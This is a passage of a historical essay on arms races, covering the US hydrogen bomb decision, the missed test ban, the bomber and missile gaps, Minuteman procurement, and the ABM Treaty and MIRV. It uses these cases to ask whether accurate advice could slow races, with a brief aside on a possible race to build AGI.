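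Mike was the first test of an idea that Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in early 1951. A fission bomb goes off at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The explosive power of this two-stage design has no obvious upper limit. Mike needed too much refrigeration equipment to be a usable weapon, but Bravo showed that the design could fit in a plane.

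The Layer Cake was a practical bomb, but chemical explosives could not compress enough fuel to make it much bigger. About 80 percent of its energy came from fission. This alone did not make it a lesser kind of bomb, since Wellerstein and Geist report the same proportion for Mike. The two designs differed in how far they could be scaled up and how much energy they released for their weight. The Layer Cake released about a tenth as much energy for its weight as the first American hydrogen bombs that a plane could carry. York therefore dated the first true Soviet superbomb to November 1955, three years after Mike.

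He then imagined that the United States had renounced the Super in 1950 but taken the rest of the GAC's advice, improving its fission bombs and testing the booster. In this scenario, the Soviets still explode the Layer Cake in August 1953, as they did in reality. The Americans have already tested King by then, so the Soviets only match them in the damage one bomb can do.

American analysts soon learn from the debris that the Soviet bomb used fusion, and Washington orders a crash program. If this program took as long as the real one had, its first two-stage test would come in April 1956. York expected it to go faster because the government would have broader support than in 1950. The designers would also have several more years of theory, the results of the booster test, and fast electronic computers, which had barely been ready when scientists planned Mike.

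| First two-stage test | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, the two countries test within months of each other. York thought the order would hardly matter, because a country typically needs several years to go from a successful prototype to a large stockpile, and the United States could produce weapons faster. In the most probable case, the Soviets take longer because no American test has shown them that a better design exists, so the Americans keep a substantial lead despite starting late.

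He added that the American stock of fission bombs would have protected the country even if the Soviets had somehow built a hydrogen bomb first. By DuBridge's rule, the Soviet bomb of 1955 would have destroyed about 2.2 times the area that King could, and a bomb the size of Mike about 7.4 times. The Soviets were not close to having many bombs of Mike's size.

York thought that if the United States had waited, the two-stage design might have stayed undiscovered until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, who were both more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk. Eisenhower did seriously consider a halt to testing in 1954, after fallout from Bravo sickened Japanese fishermen and killed one. Galison and Bernstein report that he reluctantly gave up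 the idea in June because his defense secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, all opposed it. A more willing president would have improved the odds, though perhaps not by much.

Sakharov's judgement concerns how likely Stalin was to hold back. York's argument concerns how much the United States would have lost by holding back if Stalin did not. In the earlier assurance game, holding back against a racing rival was worth 0. If York is right that waiting would have done little harm, that figure should be closer to the 2 from racing. At 1.8, a one-in-six chance of the rival's restraint would be enough to justify holding back, instead of two in three. The chance with Stalin may have been lower still, but the risk looks much smaller than it did to Truman. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would still be the better choice whatever the rival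 did.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, also thinks the United States could have skipped a crash program in 1950 and come out well, even if the Soviets had raced ahead.

### Bundy's political objection

Bundy found York persuasive "technically, but not politically." He thought any president who unilaterally stayed out of the race would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviets then seemed to make a breakthrough.

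The public reaction to the Layer Cake suggests how Americans could have responded if the United States had held back. Four days before the test, the Soviet premier Georgi Malenkov declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Many Americans could see the Soviets as ahead, even though Mike had already exploded with 25 times the energy, because the Soviet bomb, unlike Mike, was a weapon. In York's alternative history, the president would have had no Mike to point to and would have had to tell the country that Malenkov's bomb was not a true superbomb and that a large fission bomb was just as good.

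York also knew how the race had come out, which officials at the time did not. In a memorandum written after the Teller-Ulam idea had made success look likely, Foster, the acting secretary of defense, said the government could "only assume that the Russians may be as far along as we are." He thought it would be disastrous if they were the first to have about a hundred deliverable hydrogen bombs. York's point about production applies to a stockpile of that size, which is far more than one test device. But a president who relied on that point would have had to trust an estimate of Soviet factories that he could not check.

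Better advice would have helped with the military question more than the political one. Even if an adviser had given Truman York's whole argument in January 1950 and convinced him, Truman would still have had to face Congress and the voters. Bundy faults Acheson for treating opinion in Congress and the country as fixed, when a president can try to change it. But Bundy doesn't say how Truman could have tried to change that opinion while keeping the whole subject secret.

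### The test ban that nobody offered

Bundy therefore thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, but that his way of deciding large matters suited this case badly. Truman handed the problem to three advisers instead of trying to understand it himself. Bundy thinks a president whose experts have three opinions should understand all three, and should ask for something better when they offer him a crude choice between racing ahead and falling behind.

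Bundy thought the better option was an agreement that neither country would set off a thermonuclear explosion large enough to send traces into the international atmosphere. He worked this out with hindsight, but its core was already in the pledge Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed in the GAC's report.

Like the pledge, the ban would have needed no inspectors. A country that never tested a hydrogen bomb could not trust it to work, and aircraft outside its borders could collect the debris from any large test. This mattered because the Soviets rejected intrusive inspections, and Washington would not accept an agreement it could not verify. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, which nobody could have monitored anyway.

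Fallout from the 1953 Layer Cake test disproved McMahon's claim that fusion fuel would leave no trace on distant instruments. Fermi, Hans Bethe and two other physicists studied the fallout and found evidence of "a substantial thermonuclear reaction." They estimated how much uranium the bomb had contained and how much energy had come from fusion, and concluded that it did not use the Teller-Ulam design.

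Negotiators would still have had to decide which explosions to forbid. The GAC wanted to test the booster, which used a little fusion, and Bethe later called the Layer Cake "a glorified booster." A limit on the share of energy from fusion would not have separated the Layer Cake from Mike. A limit on total yield might have worked better, but one low enough to forbid the Layer Cake, below 400 kilotons, would also have forbidden King.

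A ban also had to come early, because it could not prevent the two-stage bomb from existing once either country had exploded one. The atmospheric test ban of 1963 relied on much the same kind of monitoring, but by then both countries had large hydrogen bombs.

Bundy's complaint is that neither government even explored the offer. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted it promptly, or that it would have stopped the weapon from ever being built. The evidence supports his complaint well. It also shows that a ban on large tests would have been easy to check, but it can't show that Stalin would have signed one.

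### The attempt to postpone the first test

The idea came up again before Mike. In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of consultants on disarmament. Its five members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*, the panel accepted Oppenheimer as chairman in early May and decided to seek Bundy, then a young academic, as executive secretary. So when Bundy wrote about the missed test ban thirty years later, he was defending an idea he had once worked on.

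Acheson expected the panel to study long-term arms control, but its members wanted to stop the test scheduled for that autumn and seek a ban on all thermonuclear tests. They argued that a successful test would spur the Soviets on and prove that such a bomb was possible. The United States and its allies also had more cities worth attacking with hydrogen bombs than the Soviet bloc did.

The panel's experts disagreed about how Moscow would behave. The minutes of its June meeting, enclosed in Bundy (1952), *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, do not name them. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay and thought the Soviets would clearly build such weapons in any case. He thought their leaders would bargain seriously only if events convinced them that arms control was in their interest, and that statements of good intentions would not persuade them. A scientific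 guest disagreed. He thought an American success would greatly stimulate the Soviet program, and that without it the Soviets would not necessarily have gone ahead, because the hydrogen bomb was more a weapon of horror than one that could decide a war. Bundy warned Dulles that he had made the positions sound more definite than they were.

The Russian records mostly support the Soviet specialist, since Moscow had ordered a hydrogen bomb more than two years before the meeting. But the Soviet reaction to later American tests showed that the scientist was right about the stimulus.

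Bush took the case for postponement to Acheson, adding that a test days before the presidential election would burden the next president with a more dangerous world. Paul Nitze, the head of Acheson's policy planning staff, replied that the Soviets could use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that detection from a distance would always work, and hoped that an American lead might frighten Moscow into an agreement. York's argument is a partial answer to Nitze's first point. If the Soviets had broken a ban with a surprise test, they would still have needed years to build a stockpile, during which the Americans could have responded. That answer would have been weaker if the Soviets had secretly built factories for the weapon before testing it.

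The panel finished its paper on the timing of the test around the beginning of September. Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, but he would almost certainly have rejected it.

Others wanted a much shorter delay for different reasons. Bethe wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on September 9 to ask for a test date after the election, ideally November 15. He feared that politicians would use the test in the campaign, that voters would think the country invincible, and that Western Europeans would be alarmed. By then he thought the bomb inevitable, and he did not ask for a pause in the race. Bundy writes that Truman thought waiting for the election would let politics affect national security, while Galison and Bernstein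 say he tried to get a short delay. Both can be true, because Truman would not order a postponement but let officials know that he would welcome a technical reason for one. They found none, and Mike went off on schedule.

### What Soviet designers learned from American tests

The panel had also warned that fallout from the test would give Soviet scientists clues to the American design. York thought this "may well have" happened, and it is one reason he believed the Soviets would have been slower if the Americans had held back.

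The Russian documents make it unlikely that Soviet scientists learned the main idea, using radiation to squeeze the fusion fuel, from Mike's fallout. On December 2, 1952, a month after the test, Beria told officials that the Americans had tested something like the Layer Cake, and ordered them to "marshal every effort" to finish their own. Nearly a year later the government ordered a bigger single-stage bomb. In January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb in which hot gas from a fission explosion would squeeze the fusion fuel. Goncharov finds no sign in their memorandum that they understood how to use radiation instead. Soviet equipment for collecting and analyzing debris was probably not good enough in 1952 to reveal much.

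The news of Bravo seems to have been more help to the Soviet designers, because it convinced them that the Americans had found an efficient way to make very large bombs. They had just given up on the Tube and did not believe a single-stage bomb could explain the explosion, so only a two-stage design was left. They worked out how to compress the fuel with radiation in March and April 1954, within weeks of the test. York was therefore right that American tests pushed the Soviets along, although knowing that a solution existed probably mattered more than fallout.

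Any estimate of how long they would have needed without this push is a guess. Sakharov had proposed compressing the Layer Cake with a separate atomic explosion as early as January 1949. In 1952, before Mike, his colleague Viktor Davidenko was urging the theorists to take up two-stage designs. Wellerstein and Geist argue that the Layer Cake also led them toward a two-stage design, since the second stage of the 1955 bomb was essentially a Layer Cake without its chemical explosives. In the 1970s, York treated the 1953 bomb as a step the Americans had skipped.

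The Soviets had another option that York did not consider, a larger single-stage bomb with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, which was ready to test by August 1955. It needed about four times as much nuclear material as the two-stage bomb, so they put the test off and dropped the design once the two-stage bomb worked. If they had not discovered the two-stage design, they might well have tested this one. At its predicted yield it would have destroyed about 2.3 times the area that King could, which would hardly have upset the military balance. But the Soviets could have announced a megaton bomb in 1955, and an American president who had held back would have faced Bundy's political problem two or three years earlier than in York's most probable case.

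York's dates for the American bomb are uncertain too. In 1952 Bethe attributed the Teller-Ulam idea to a series of accidents and a moment of inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller thought it followed naturally from earlier work and that more effort would have produced it sooner. By York's account, the idea came during calculations for a 1951 test that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. A government that had renounced the Super might have canceled that test. If Bethe, not Teller, was right, a crash program that began in 1953 could have taken much longer than York allowed.

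## Races based on false beliefs about the rival

*Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) describes two races in which the Americans were wrong about their rival. During the Second World War, physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany decided against a crash program in 1942. In the late 1950s, defense experts urged a rapid buildup of ICBMs to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets had only a handful of ICBMs. Truman, by contrast, was right about his rival when he ordered a hydrogen bomb, because Stalin was already working on one, even if Truman could safely have waited.

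Belfield thinks the main effect of both sprints was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He worries that AI researchers will one day convince themselves that a rival, most likely China, has a real chance of building AGI first, and will back a sprint of their own. He advises them to make sure they are really in a race, to be careful when officials insist on secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

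If false beliefs start races, truthful advisers could prevent some of them, because a leader in an assurance game may stop racing after learning that the rival isn't racing. But both American programs continued after the truth became known, and the declassified papers also change parts of Belfield's account.

Belfield did not claim that most races begin this way. A reader objected that he had only briefly mentioned cases in which Americans underestimated a rival, as they did when forecasting the first Soviet atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that he had not shown an overall pattern and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale.

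### The German bomb project

The physicists had good reason to worry at first. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. The German war office started a secret project after a meeting on April 29, 1939, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote their letter to Roosevelt.

Belfield describes the letter as a call for the Manhattan Project, but by Ord's account it led at first only to a badly run committee with little money. British scientists made more progress on the theory and sent Washington a report, but the head of the American program filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to tell the Americans about it.

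Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. According to Belfield, Hitler decided against one in June 1942. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German arms factories needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, also could not rule out that a fission explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

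So Germany had not yet dropped out when Roosevelt gave his approval. An honest adviser in 1941 could only have told him that the Germans had a modest project that might grow. The fear became clearly mistaken eight months later, around the time the heavy American spending began. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Accurate intelligence in the summer of 1942 could therefore have saved most of the money, though Roosevelt would also have had to trust Hitler not to change his mind. Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to act as they did, given what they knew.

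By late 1944, at least some of the scientists knew that there was no German bomb program to deter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this from a British colleague that fall and resigned from the Manhattan Project. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whose book *The Doomsday Machine* is one of Belfield's main sources, writes that no other scientist did so. He adds that officials feared others would follow Rotblat and threatened to deport him if he revealed his reasons, so he kept them to himself. But a reader who knew Rotblat's 1985 account pointed out that his colleagues at Los Alamos had access to the same information. Secrecy may have kept Rotblat from setting a public example, but it doesn't fully explain why nearly everyone else stayed.

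Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July. That month seventy scientists signed a petition by Szilárd, recalling that they had begun the work as a defense against Germany. They asked Truman to decide personally whether to use the bomb, and not to use it unless Japan had refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. By then the war with Japan had given the project a purpose that didn't depend on the German threat, and its managers were working to a strict timetable to have the bombs ready before the war ended.

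### The bomber gap

The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet aircraft in the mid-1950s. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Americans thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred that there could be 40. Analysts later forecast 500 Bisons by mid-1960, along with 300 Bears, another heavy bomber. Army intelligence dissented because the Soviets were building two or three Bisons a month and would need to build more than ten to meet the forecast. They ultimately built fewer than 100. By 1958, better analysis and the first photographs from U-2 spy planes had brought the forecasts close to reality. The American bomber fleet had meanwhile grown to more than 2,500, by Belfield's count.

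Correcting this error helped create the next one. In November 1957 a panel of experts told Eisenhower that low Soviet bomber production probably meant Moscow was shifting much of its effort to long-range missiles. The panel was broadly right, but it could not know how many missiles would follow.

### The Gaither Report and Eisenhower's doubts

The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket in October. The panel delivered its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, on November 7. People usually call it the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. More than ninety people had worked on it, including the advisers Ernest Lawrence, who had lobbied for the Super, and Robert Lovett, who as secretary of defense had dismissed the plan to postpone the Mike test.

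The government asked the Security Resources Panel (1957) how to protect civilians, and the panel concluded that their safety depended mainly on the Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force meant to deter an attack. It warned that the Soviets might have ICBMs by 1959 and that the bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them. It recommended increasing the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, protecting and dispersing the bombers, and building fallout shelters across the country. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years and the rest another $25 billion, when the whole defense budget was $38 billion a year.

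The panel admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and called for better intelligence. It still called the next two years critical and said that failing to act at once would create an unacceptable risk. Lovett told the National Security Council that the members had reached their conclusions against their own inclination, and there is little reason to doubt that they were sincere.

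Eisenhower had heard the main findings three days earlier. According to the US State Department's notes of that meeting, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), he thought that American forces were stronger than the panel had suggested and that the United States could spread its bombers among overseas bases and threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for the next five years, and he thought the Americans could strike harder than the Soviets during that time. A few days before the meeting, a group of scientists had told him that the country was not behind but would have to work hard to avoid falling behind.

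His other reasons were economic and political. He said Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, but he expected the contest to last until the Soviet system changed from within. He wanted steady improvement instead of "government by crisis." At the Council meeting, recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), he asked whether the program would require government controls on the economy and remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole plan regardless of its effect on the people. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that spending so much on weapons and shelters could leave too little for the economic and political struggle with Moscow.

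Eisenhower did not know how many missiles the Soviets would build either. He argued that even if they got some ICBMs first, they would not gain a decisive advantage over a large and scattered bomber force. He could therefore resist the alarm without first proving it false. He did accept some of the advice, agreeing that the bombers needed more protection and that defense spending would have to rise. In McMillan's *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, the American program ended in early 1964 with 144 Polaris missiles on submarines and 180 Atlas and Titan ICBMs, far short of the 600 ICBMs the panel had wanted.

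### How analysts came to expect hundreds of missiles

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies changed their forecast for the first Soviet ICBM force from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The CIA (1957) expected up to 10 missiles at first and thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ones. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could do. The Defense Department didn't start giving Congress figures for what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960, as Greg Thielmann points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

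Over the next four years the forecasts fell a long way:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25, with the Air Force dissenting at about 50 |

The August figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June figure from the military historian John Gresham. In *Of myths and missiles*, the historian Dwayne Day puts the real number at four.

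Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, reviewed the mistake in a 1968 paper now in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The analysts could follow Soviet test flights well but could not see the factories or most of the possible missile sites. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, drafted a note admitting that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal." He wrote that the analysts could have waited if the weapon had been less important, but that they did not feel free to wait on the ICBM.

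The analysts filled the gap by reasoning about what the Soviets ought to want. A few hundred missiles could threaten the American bomber bases in 1961, before the United States had missiles in protected silos, so the analysts expected Moscow to seize the chance. In August 1960 they still could not identify any operational launch sites or troops in training, but they decided that this lack of evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. In a footnote to the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, Army intelligence objected that much of the evidence suggested the missiles were not there, and that dismissing it led to unrealistic overestimates.

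Belfield writes that dissenting views from the Army and Navy were sidelined. The two services lost the argument, but the published estimate included their lower forecast alongside the others, where readers with the right clearance could see it. Even their forecast was more than ten times too high.

Many experts outside the intelligence agencies believed the larger numbers too. Ellsberg arrived at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. He recalled working seventy-hour weeks on secret studies. His colleagues were brilliant, he said, and felt they understood the danger better than the generals or the president did. He and another young analyst didn't join the generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. He later concluded that they had been "working conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem," and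 that access to secrets had misled them. Belfield thinks the mood at RAND closely resembles the mood among people who work on AI risk.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." When his son asked why he exaggerated, he explained that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. An adviser trying to tell an American president the truth therefore had to see through Khrushchev's efforts to hide Soviet weakness.

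### What the estimate of September 1961 said

Following Ellsberg, Belfield dates the discovery of the error to an estimate of June 7, 1961, and says that it found exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The declassified papers support a later date and a higher number. On September 21, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) expressly revised the June estimate and cut it sharply. Using new evidence, including the first firm identification of launch complexes, analysts put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. They allowed that the Soviets might be able to fire only a few missiles, from the test range and one other site, "perhaps Plesetsk." Historians now think there were four missiles at Plesetsk, as Ellsberg says, but the estimate given to the president did not include that figure. Joan and John Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credit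 U-2 flights and the Corona spy satellites with the breakthrough.

A more important correction concerns Belfield's claim that the Soviets decided against an ICBM buildup in 1958. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, while hurrying to develop a better model. By that account, the Soviets had only postponed a buildup. The analysts expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practicable.

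The new estimate changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles. He reasoned that if the Soviets had passed up their one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, they were probably not bent on world conquest as Hitler had been. The official estimate revised the number but still projected a large future force.

### A thousand Minutemen

In early 1961, as John Kennedy took office, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported plans for 500 of the new solid-fuel Minuteman ICBMs. Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, pressed for 10,000. Gresham says that Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, wanted a force the size of the Soviet one but had to rely on estimates that came through Power's command. The United States eventually built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

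Ellsberg told The Real News Network that by the time of the new estimate, the government was planning for 1,000 Minutemen or more. He said officials asked whether this was enough and concluded that it was, but nobody asked whether it was too many, or whether the Soviets might now be willing to negotiate a ban on missile tests. The number seems to have come more from a contest between the Air Force's demands and McNamara's wish to limit them than from any count of Soviet missiles. To match the force analysts reported in September, McNamara would have needed a few dozen missiles.

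In a 1967 speech, quoted by the website Weapons and Warfare, McNamara explained the buildup of Minuteman and Polaris missiles as insurance. The Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could build many more, and he could not be sure they wouldn't. He said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

His explanation only partly supports the idea that better advice would slow a race, because the missing information was about the future. The September estimate had corrected the number of missiles the Soviets already had, but it said there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many they would want by 1966, in which case even a perfect adviser could not have reported their decision.

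### Why the programs outlived the mistake

Momentum explains fairly well why the Manhattan Project continued. By late 1944 the government had built most of the enormous project, and the physicists Robert Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer later described how hard it seemed to stop. Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than never starting one. The war with Japan would have been a strong reason to continue anyway, so momentum alone may not have been decisive.

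Momentum might have kept the Minuteman program going at 500 missiles, but it explains less well why the plan roughly doubled while the supposed missile gap was disappearing. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that any gap favored the United States. Kennedy then said publicly that it was too early to judge, although Richard Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy knew there was no gap.

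The Air Force had an interest in high estimates, since more Soviet missiles justified more American ones. It gave the highest figure in August 1960, and in September 1961 it again dissented with a higher figure, predicting 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their lower figures may also have reflected their interests. Thielmann thinks it is hard to be certain about the Air Force's motives. Its interests help to explain the pressure for thousands of missiles, though the Air Force didn't get that many.

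Domestic politics probably made the program harder to cut. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, telling a television audience in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in these decisive weapons in the early 1960s. Day rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he became president. Kennedy had won a very close election partly by promising to restore American strength, and he would have found it awkward to announce that Eisenhower had already built enough. Eisenhower said in his final State of the Union address that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap looked like another, but he had been unable to persuade the public.

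Secrecy seems less important here than Belfield suggests. He thinks officials helped keep the myth alive by classifying the new estimate above Top Secret. But a month later the government made the truth fairly plain in a speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, and the buildup continued. The speech may even have worsened relations. Belfield suggests that Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, took it as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Belfield also describes the largest nuclear explosion in history, on October 30, as part of the immediate Soviet response, though the Soviets can hardly have prepared that bomb in the nine days after Gilpatric spoke.

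McNamara's insurance argument is harder to dismiss, because the Soviets did build up later in the decade. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. In 1957, analysts had made the opposite mistake and expected too large a buildup. But the Soviets were partly reacting to the American missiles, so the insurance may have helped cause the buildup it was meant to guard against.

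The figures available in September 1961 suggest that the United States could have ordered far fewer missiles at first as insurance against a Soviet buildup. Analysts thought the Soviets might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Even at the higher rate, starting from 125 in the middle of that year, the Soviets would not have reached 1,000 until 1969. The analysts also expected to detect the construction this required. Time reported that American factories would produce 30 Minutemen a month, or 360 a year. Silos also take time to build, but a government that kept the factories ready could have waited for signs of a Soviet buildup and still stayed ahead.

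That would have required Kennedy and McNamara to trust the new intelligence only months after it had overturned the old. The analysts claimed good coverage of just over half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and the Air Force still rejected their count. A cautious leader could accept that the missile gap did not exist and still doubt that he would have advance warning of a future one.

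## Weapons that leaders limited and weapons they built anyway

In December 1962, Robert McNamara advised Kennedy to buy twice as many strategic weapons as any reasonable person would call sufficient, according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). Less than five years later, he gave a speech explaining why such caution feeds an arms race, and announced a new weapon in the same speech.

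### McNamara's warning and the weapon he announced with it

The new weapon was an *anti-ballistic missile* (ABM) system, which fires missiles to destroy incoming warheads. On September 18, 1967, McNamara told editors and publishers in San Francisco that work on new nuclear weapons had "a kind of mad momentum" of its own. Once a weapon worked well, he said, many people would press to build far more of it than was prudent. He also said that each superpower would react to what the other built, or even might build, whatever either side intended.

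Missile defense illustrated the problem. McNamara said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Each country felt safe because it could retaliate on this scale even after a surprise attack. If one built a nationwide defense, the other would add enough warheads to overwhelm it. McNamara had privately estimated that if the Americans built a $10 billion system and the Soviets did nothing, a war that began with an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviets and only 15 million Americans. The Soviets would therefore have to counter the system.

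*U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported the next day that nearly three-quarters of McNamara's speech dealt with the Soviet-American balance. McNamara thought a $40 billion system against the Soviets would be futile, but he said the United States would build a "thin" system, for about $5 billion, to stop the few missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that a Chinese attack could kill 5 to 10 million Americans without a defense, and fewer than a million with one. McNamara warned that the thin system would create strong pressure to build the larger one, and said the country must resist that pressure. Senator J. William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long."

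McNamara had spent months trying to avoid this decision. The Soviets were building a missile defense around Moscow, and many in Congress and the military wanted to match it. The historian Stephan Kieninger reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) that President Lyndon Johnson feared "a helluva political crisis" if he did nothing, while McNamara urged him to hold out. According to the Office of the Historian, McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, but that deploying one was still wrong.

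Talks with Moscow might have let Johnson avoid deploying missile defenses. In June 1967 he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained over lunch why such defenses were destabilizing. Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) calls "bemused," saw nothing provocative in them and had no authority from the Politburo to bargain. By August 2, McNamara had drafted the speech announcing the thin system, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967).

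Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls McNamara's speech the most puzzling event in the affair. It makes more sense as a compromise. Johnson had heard the case against missile defense from his secretary of defense and seems to have accepted much of it, but he faced the same political problem that Bundy thought would have defeated a president who gave up the hydrogen bomb. McNamara got a smaller system than Congress wanted, and he got to explain publicly why it should stay small.

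### How missile defense came under a treaty

Nixon turned Johnson's thin missile defense into Safeguard, which would protect missile bases first and might later cover cities. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. When the Americans proposed the following April that each side defend only its capital, the Soviets quickly agreed. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) explains that the Soviets wanted to avoid an expensive race in defenses, and that an agreement limited to defenses would also let them continue modernizing their missiles. Scientists advising Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, preferred a complete ban on defenses. They called it the cheapest, simplest and most stable choice,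 and probably the quickest to negotiate.

Nixon and Kissinger resisted a complete ban on missile defenses. Kieninger thinks they feared that a ban would undermine the case for MIRV, the technology that lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The head of the Soviet delegation was still exploring a ban in July 1971, but Nixon refused to let his own delegation propose one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, allowed each side two sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

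The treaty is still a strong case of restraint. Both countries gave up nationwide defenses, which many officials on both sides had wanted, largely for the reason McNamara had given in 1967. The agreement was easier to reach because satellites can photograph the large radars and launch sites that defenses need, and because few experts expected a defense to stop a large attack. Nixon also could not be sure that Congress would keep paying for one.

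### Why MIRV stayed free

In Moscow, the two leaders also signed a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. By Kieninger's figures, it allowed the Soviets about 1,600 ICBMs and the Americans 1,054. The two sides would check compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). But the agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

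This mattered because MIRV gives an advantage to whoever shoots first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one warhead can destroy one missile in its silo. An attacker uses up a missile for every missile it destroys and gains nothing. If each missile carries three accurate warheads, one missile can destroy three missiles carrying nine warheads. In a crisis, each side then has reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

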